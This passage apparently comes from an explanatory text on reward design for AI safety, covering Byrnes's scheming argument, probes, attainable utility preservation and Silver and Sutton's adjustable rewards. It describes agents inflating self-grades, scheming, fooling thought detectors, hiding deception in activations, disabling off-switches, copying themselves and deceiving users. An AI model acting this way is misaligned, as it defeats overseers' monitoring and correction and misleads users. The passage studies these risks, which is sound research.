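The experiment shows that a reward can train wireheading, but it can't show whether the models aimed at reward. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, and Turner limits his argument to methods of that kind. Under such a method, a model that happens to give itself high grades will give them more often, whether or not it has any concept of reward. One could test for the difference by telling a trained model that a grade of 0.5 now earns the most reward. A model that seeks reward and believes the statement should switch to 0.5 at once, while one with a habit of awarding itself 1 should continue until further training changes the habit.

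Africa and Ting caution that the two models they tested, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, may not represent larger ones, and that giving a high grade is the simplest form of tampering. Separating the grade from the reward removed the direct incentive for these models to inflate it. A more capable model might still inflate its grades if it understood that developers use them to decide which model to deploy. Such a model would be seeking influence in Redwood Research's sense, and taking its grades out of the payoff wouldn't remove that incentive.

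## Can internal reward make an agent safer?

In 2025 Steven Byrnes argued that rewarding an agent only for its visible behaviour would teach it to avoid getting caught, and that a safe agent may need a reward that depends on what it is thinking. Internal reward can also fail, as it did when language models that graded their own work learned to inflate the grades.

### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

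In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. This covers game scores, ratings of a chatbot's answers and nearly every other reward in current use. He argues against relying on such rewards as follows:

1. Nobody can catch every violation of a rule, so a penalty for stealing is in practice a penalty for getting caught stealing.
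2. An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes break a rule without getting caught, and gain by it.
3. Its rewards therefore support "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" more consistently than "follow the rules", and a capable learner will pick up the difference.
4. Secretly acquiring money, computers and copies of itself would help an agent with almost any goal.
5. An agent that has come to like unnoticed violations will therefore want these things whenever it is confident of getting away with it.

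Byrnes calls the result *scheming*, which means acting cooperatively while looking for a chance to escape control. An agent can scheme without aiming at reward. For example, an agent that wants to write good scientific papers could also use stolen computers.

Suppose the workshop robot can save time by driving through an area reserved for people. The shortcut adds 2 to its payoff, and getting caught subtracts 10. A camera is on in nine runs out of ten, and a light shows when it is on.

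| Robot's rule | Average extra reward per run |
|---|---|
| Never take the shortcut | 0 |
| Always take it | 2 − 0.9 × 10 = −7 |
| Take it only when the camera is off | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |

Raising the penalty to 1,000 doesn't change which rule is best, because a robot that follows the third rule never receives it. Turning the camera on in 99 out of 100 runs cuts the gain to 0.02, which is still more than zero.

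The designer could hide the light, so that the robot can't tell when the camera is on. Its best rule is then never to take the shortcut. One critic of Byrnes makes a similar point about AI assistants that monitor other AI systems. They only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes. Byrnes answers that his claim is about what the agent wants. Uncertainty may deter the robot, but the robot would still take the shortcut if it became sure that the camera was off.

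Byrnes gives a similar answer to the suggestion that developers set traps, such as a camera that looks dead but is recording. A prisoner who has suffered for several failed escapes will still leave if the guards are gone and the front door is open, because the failures only taught the prisoner which attempts don't work. Byrnes recommends traps as a check on an agent, but doesn't expect them to change its desires.

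Another objection is that training covers a limited period, so secretly gaining power should appeal to an agent only if it brings reward within that period. Byrnes replies that people plan over much longer periods than they have experienced, and gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a career plan for the next 30 years. This reply is good for agents that judge imagined futures with a learned value function, but less convincing for systems that don't plan in this way.

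Byrnes accepts that training on human ratings hasn't made language models want to seize power. He thinks this is because most of their ability so far comes from imitating human text rather than from reinforcement learning. His argument is mainly about future agents that plan with a learned model of the world. It applies to language models only if reinforcement learning becomes the source of most of their ability.

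The argument shows that a reward based only on behaviour gives an agent no reason to avoid unnoticed violations, but an agent trained on such a reward won't necessarily commit them. As with Turner's example of the reward button, an agent that starts with a strong habit of following the rules may rarely try breaking them.

### Social instincts as a model

Byrnes cites people as evidence that another kind of reward is possible. He imagines a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens and gets his spouse a small bubble tea. Nobody would find out, but he still wouldn't press it, because he would know what he had done to the aliens and thinking about it would immediately feel bad. In reinforcement learning terms, the thought itself brings a negative reward.

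It isn't obvious how genes could build such a reward. People learn concepts such as "my friend" and "suffering" during their lives, so genes can't specify which neurons will represent them. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that the brain starts with simple innate detectors, such as circuits that respond to a face or a voice. A learning system then predicts when the detectors will fire, and its predictions can set off the same reactions. For example, the sight of a scuttling spider triggers an innate alarm, and once the brain has learned to predict that alarm, hearing that there is a spider behind you can trigger it too.

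The brain also has to avoid unlearning these predictions. Suppose seeing a friend in distress produces a signal of −1, and the predictor has learned this value. When you think about the friend's distress while the friend is away, the detectors don't fire. An ordinary learner with a step size of 0.1 would treat the missing signal as an error and move its prediction towards zero, reaching −0.12 after 20 thoughts. Byrnes proposes that the brain stops updating the predictor when no person is present but continues to use its predictions as rewards, so the value would stay at −1. For much the same reason, the simulated learner that had internalised its caregiver's approval kept doing as it had been taught.

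To respond to another person's feelings, the brain also has to tell them apart from its own. Byrnes suggests that when it detects a person, it briefly stops attending to signals from its own body and treats any feeling that arises then as the other person's. Sensing pleasure in someone you like would then be rewarding, and sensing it in an enemy would be unpleasant. The same circuit would make people want to be liked, because it responds strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about them.

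A related reward would be pride, which people feel when they imagine how they look to those they admire. Byrnes thinks they may do this thousands of times a day. Pride rewards how a person is acting now, so it doesn't directly encourage deception for the sake of a later result. Byrnes has made a similar proposal for a machine that makes paperclips. The machine would score each plan for the number of paperclips and for whether people stay in control, then combine the two scores. The second score must cover the whole plan, because if it covered only the final outcome, the machine could take control now and hand it back at the end.

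Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictor, but considers the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". In December 2025 he called for a new field of *reward function design* to work on such questions. He complains that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

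### Objections to a reward for thoughts

Byrnes admits that nobody can yet write the human reward function as a program. Even a copy of that function might not be safe, since by his account the circuit behind compassion also produces spite. He also warns that an AI system could learn compassion for other AI systems and be indifferent to humans.

Making a reward internal does not by itself avoid the problem. Byrnes accepts that his argument also applies to curiosity. An unnoticed theft can be just as novel as honest work. To discourage the theft, the reward would have to depend on the agent's intentions.

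An agent might also learn to fool the detector behind its internal reward. Suppose a detector reads the workshop robot's plans and imposes a penalty of 3 whenever it finds an intention to take the shortcut. With the camera off, the shortcut is then worth 2 − 3 = −1, so the robot still obeys the rule. But if the detector misses half of these plans, the shortcut is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 on average, and the robot takes it. A robot that found a way of planning that the detector always missed would gain the full 2, and would have learned to follow the rules only when the detector would notice a violation.

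Byrnes answers this objection in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He argues that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and that it updates beliefs to predict events better and desires in response to reward. If the detector reads only beliefs, a penalty makes the robot want the shortcut less but doesn't directly change how the robot represents it. Training therefore doesn't push the robot to represent its plans in a form the detector can't read.

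A week later Byrnes qualified this. Suppose the agent already has two deceptive plans, and only one sets off the detector. If the agent happens to try the other plan, the reward will make it more likely to do so again. Separating beliefs from desires therefore removes one way for an agent to learn to hide its intentions but leaves another. Byrnes also thinks people often learn to avoid thoughts that would trigger unpleasant social reactions. He considers the approach worth studying but accepts that it may not work.

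### Signals from a model's activations

Developers can already read some internal signals from language models. A *probe* is a small program that calculates a score, such as one for deception, from some of a network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Subtracting this score from the payoff creates an internal reward.

Suppose the probe reads only the first of two activations. A deceptive answer produces activations of (1, 0), so the penalty is 1. Training can remove the penalty by making the model honest, with activations of (0, 0). It can also leave the model deceptive and move the information about the deception to the second activation, giving (0, 1). The probe returns 0 in both cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves the thoughts and partly makes them harder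 to detect. In a standard language model, the same training can change both what the model does and how it represents what it is doing, so Byrnes's separation of beliefs and desires isn't available.

A penalty on a model's written reasoning carries the same risk. In some experiments, models under such a penalty continued to misbehave but stopped writing about it. If this happens, developers also lose a way to inspect the model.

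Some people think that researchers should study such training despite the risk. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* acknowledges the worry that it could ruin auditing tools if leading developers adopted it, but points out that they would find it very hard to change their highly optimised training systems, so research wouldn't automatically lead to use. Goodfire, an AI company, argues in *intentional design* for steering training while it runs. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the set-up and train again. Feedback from inside the model might let them correct a problem sooner, but Goodfire's general case doesn't show that models wouldn't learn to hide the problem.

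Developers could keep some probes out of training and use them only for auditing. In the example, a second probe that read the other activation would detect the hidden deception. But if training had also moved the information to activations that neither probe read, both would classify the model as honest.

### Penalising changes in what the agent can do

An internal penalty doesn't have to classify an agent's thoughts. It can also be based on the agent's estimates of what it could achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed such a penalty for cases where designers may have given the agent the wrong reward. Designers can redirect a robot that goes to the wrong place, but a correction comes too late if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. To keep later correction possible, *attainable utility preservation*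 discourages actions that greatly change the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

payoff = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, wait)

R is the main reward, and λ is the mixing weight. Each Qᵢ is the agent's estimate of the return it could still earn from auxiliary goal i, either after action a or after waiting. The sums run over all the auxiliary goals, which can be random.

Suppose the workshop robot has two auxiliary goals, worth 60 and 40 if it waits. Its shortest route would push a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out, and reduce these values to 30 and 38. The total change is 32, or 0.32 after dividing by 100, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty is 0.21. Going round the crate takes two extra steps, each of which changes the values by a total of 1. These steps add about 0.013 in penalties. If γ is 0.996 and reaching the goal is worth 1, they also reduce the discounted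 reward by less than 0.01. The robot therefore goes round the crate, although neither auxiliary goal refers to it.

The method penalises increases in ability as much as losses, whereas empowerment would reward increases. Suppose a robot will be switched off unless it hides. Hiding would leave it better able to pursue every auxiliary goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply. Penalising increases discourages the robot from hiding, whether or not anyone is watching. In this respect the method addresses Byrnes's concern about unnoticed violations, as long as the robot estimates the effects of its actions accurately.

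Comparing options over a single step can miss delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot stays on, and the robot will shut down unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. With γ at 0.996, disabling it now is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the robot could still disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1, even though a robot that keeps waiting will shut down and receive almost no reward. Turner and colleagues solve this by having the agent simulate several more steps of waiting after each option before it compares them.

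They tested the method in five small grid worlds. In the first three, the agent should avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person or disabling an off-switch, respectively. In the fourth, it should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back. In the fifth, it should let a pallet reach a person undisturbed. All but two of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

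| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full penalty, but no planning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Comparison with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Earlier method based on reachable states | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
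| No penalty or planning | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The failures with the vase show why the choice of comparison matters. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken. An agent that compares the present with that outcome is penalized for as long as the vase is intact, so it rescues the vase, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt.

The agents used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. However, they designed the worlds to test particular properties, and the full method relied on a perfect model, which a robot in a real workshop wouldn't have.

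The designer also has to choose λ. If it is too small, the side effects return. In these worlds, reaching the goal ended the run and left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the total reward for finishing was 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does its job. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the agent's estimates with scores from separate overseers and adjust the weight automatically. They report fewer ethical violations in text-based games without a loss of reward.

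### Fixed drives and adjustable rewards

Designers of more general agents also have to decide which parts of the payoff should be able to change. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposes an agent with a fixed *intrinsic cost*, which measures its present discomfort much as pain and hunger do in animals. A trained critic predicts the intrinsic cost to come, and the agent looks for actions that keep the total low:

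total cost = intrinsic cost + critic's prediction of later intrinsic cost

The intrinsic cost and the critic are a reward and a value function with the signs reversed. Suppose the workshop robot has a low battery. Driving to the dock has a cost of 1 now and a predicted cost of 2 later, while staying put has a cost of 0 now and 8 later. The robot goes to the dock, because 3 is less than 8. Training changes the critic but not the intrinsic cost, so it can't remove the penalty for an empty battery. It also can't correct a mistake in the intrinsic cost, so the designer has to get that right in advance, including any part that should make the agent care about people.

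David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton propose an adjustable reward in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Their agents would learn mainly from measurements such as profit, exam results and energy use. A neural network would combine these measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal. If the user asked to get fitter, for example, the reward could depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would then learn from the user's feedback on how satisfied they were, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning. This resembles the optimal reward problem, with the user's feedback as the designer's objective. Most of the measurements are external rewards, but Silver and Sutton also list hunger, pleasure and pain.

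In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes criticises the plan with examples that include an agent attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker to raise the step count. The reward might be the number of steps in thousands plus ten times the user's satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the user then complains about the shaker, the network cuts the weight on steps from 1 to 0.1.

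| What happens | Reward before the cut | Reward after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| User walks 8,000 steps, satisfaction 0.9 | 17 | 9.8 |
| Shaker adds 40,000 steps, user notices, satisfaction 0 | 40 | 4 |
| Shaker adds 40,000 steps, user is deceived, satisfaction 0.9 | 49 | 13 |

The user's feedback works against a trick the user notices, but the agent earns the most reward by hiding the trick, both before and after the correction. Byrnes adds that a capable agent could also force the user to report satisfaction. Some of the agent's plans, such as copying itself to computers the user doesn't control, would leave no time for correction. He concludes that adjusting the reward doesn't help if every available setting leads a capable agent to behave badly.

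Silver partly anticipated this criticism. He said in a podcast that an agent with the overall goal of supporting human well-being could respond to signs of distress by changing how it combines its measurements. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that the agent could earn more by manipulating the signs of distress. Sutton has questioned in a talk why people expect the worst of AI systems that don't exist yet. Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton also make predictions about how such systems will learn.

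One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve most of this problem anyway, because an agent that cheats on its reward won't become very capable. Byrnes expects ordinary testing and retraining to remove cheating that developers can see, but not cheating by an agent that anticipates the tests.

He supports his claim that every setting is dangerous with examples and a challenge to propose a reward that he can't find a way to exploit, but he hasn't proved it. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists. Rewarding the agent only for results within the next hour would reduce the danger, because the agent would have less reason to plan a deception that takes months. However, this would also discourage it from planning months of useful work, which Silver and Sutton want agents to be able to do.
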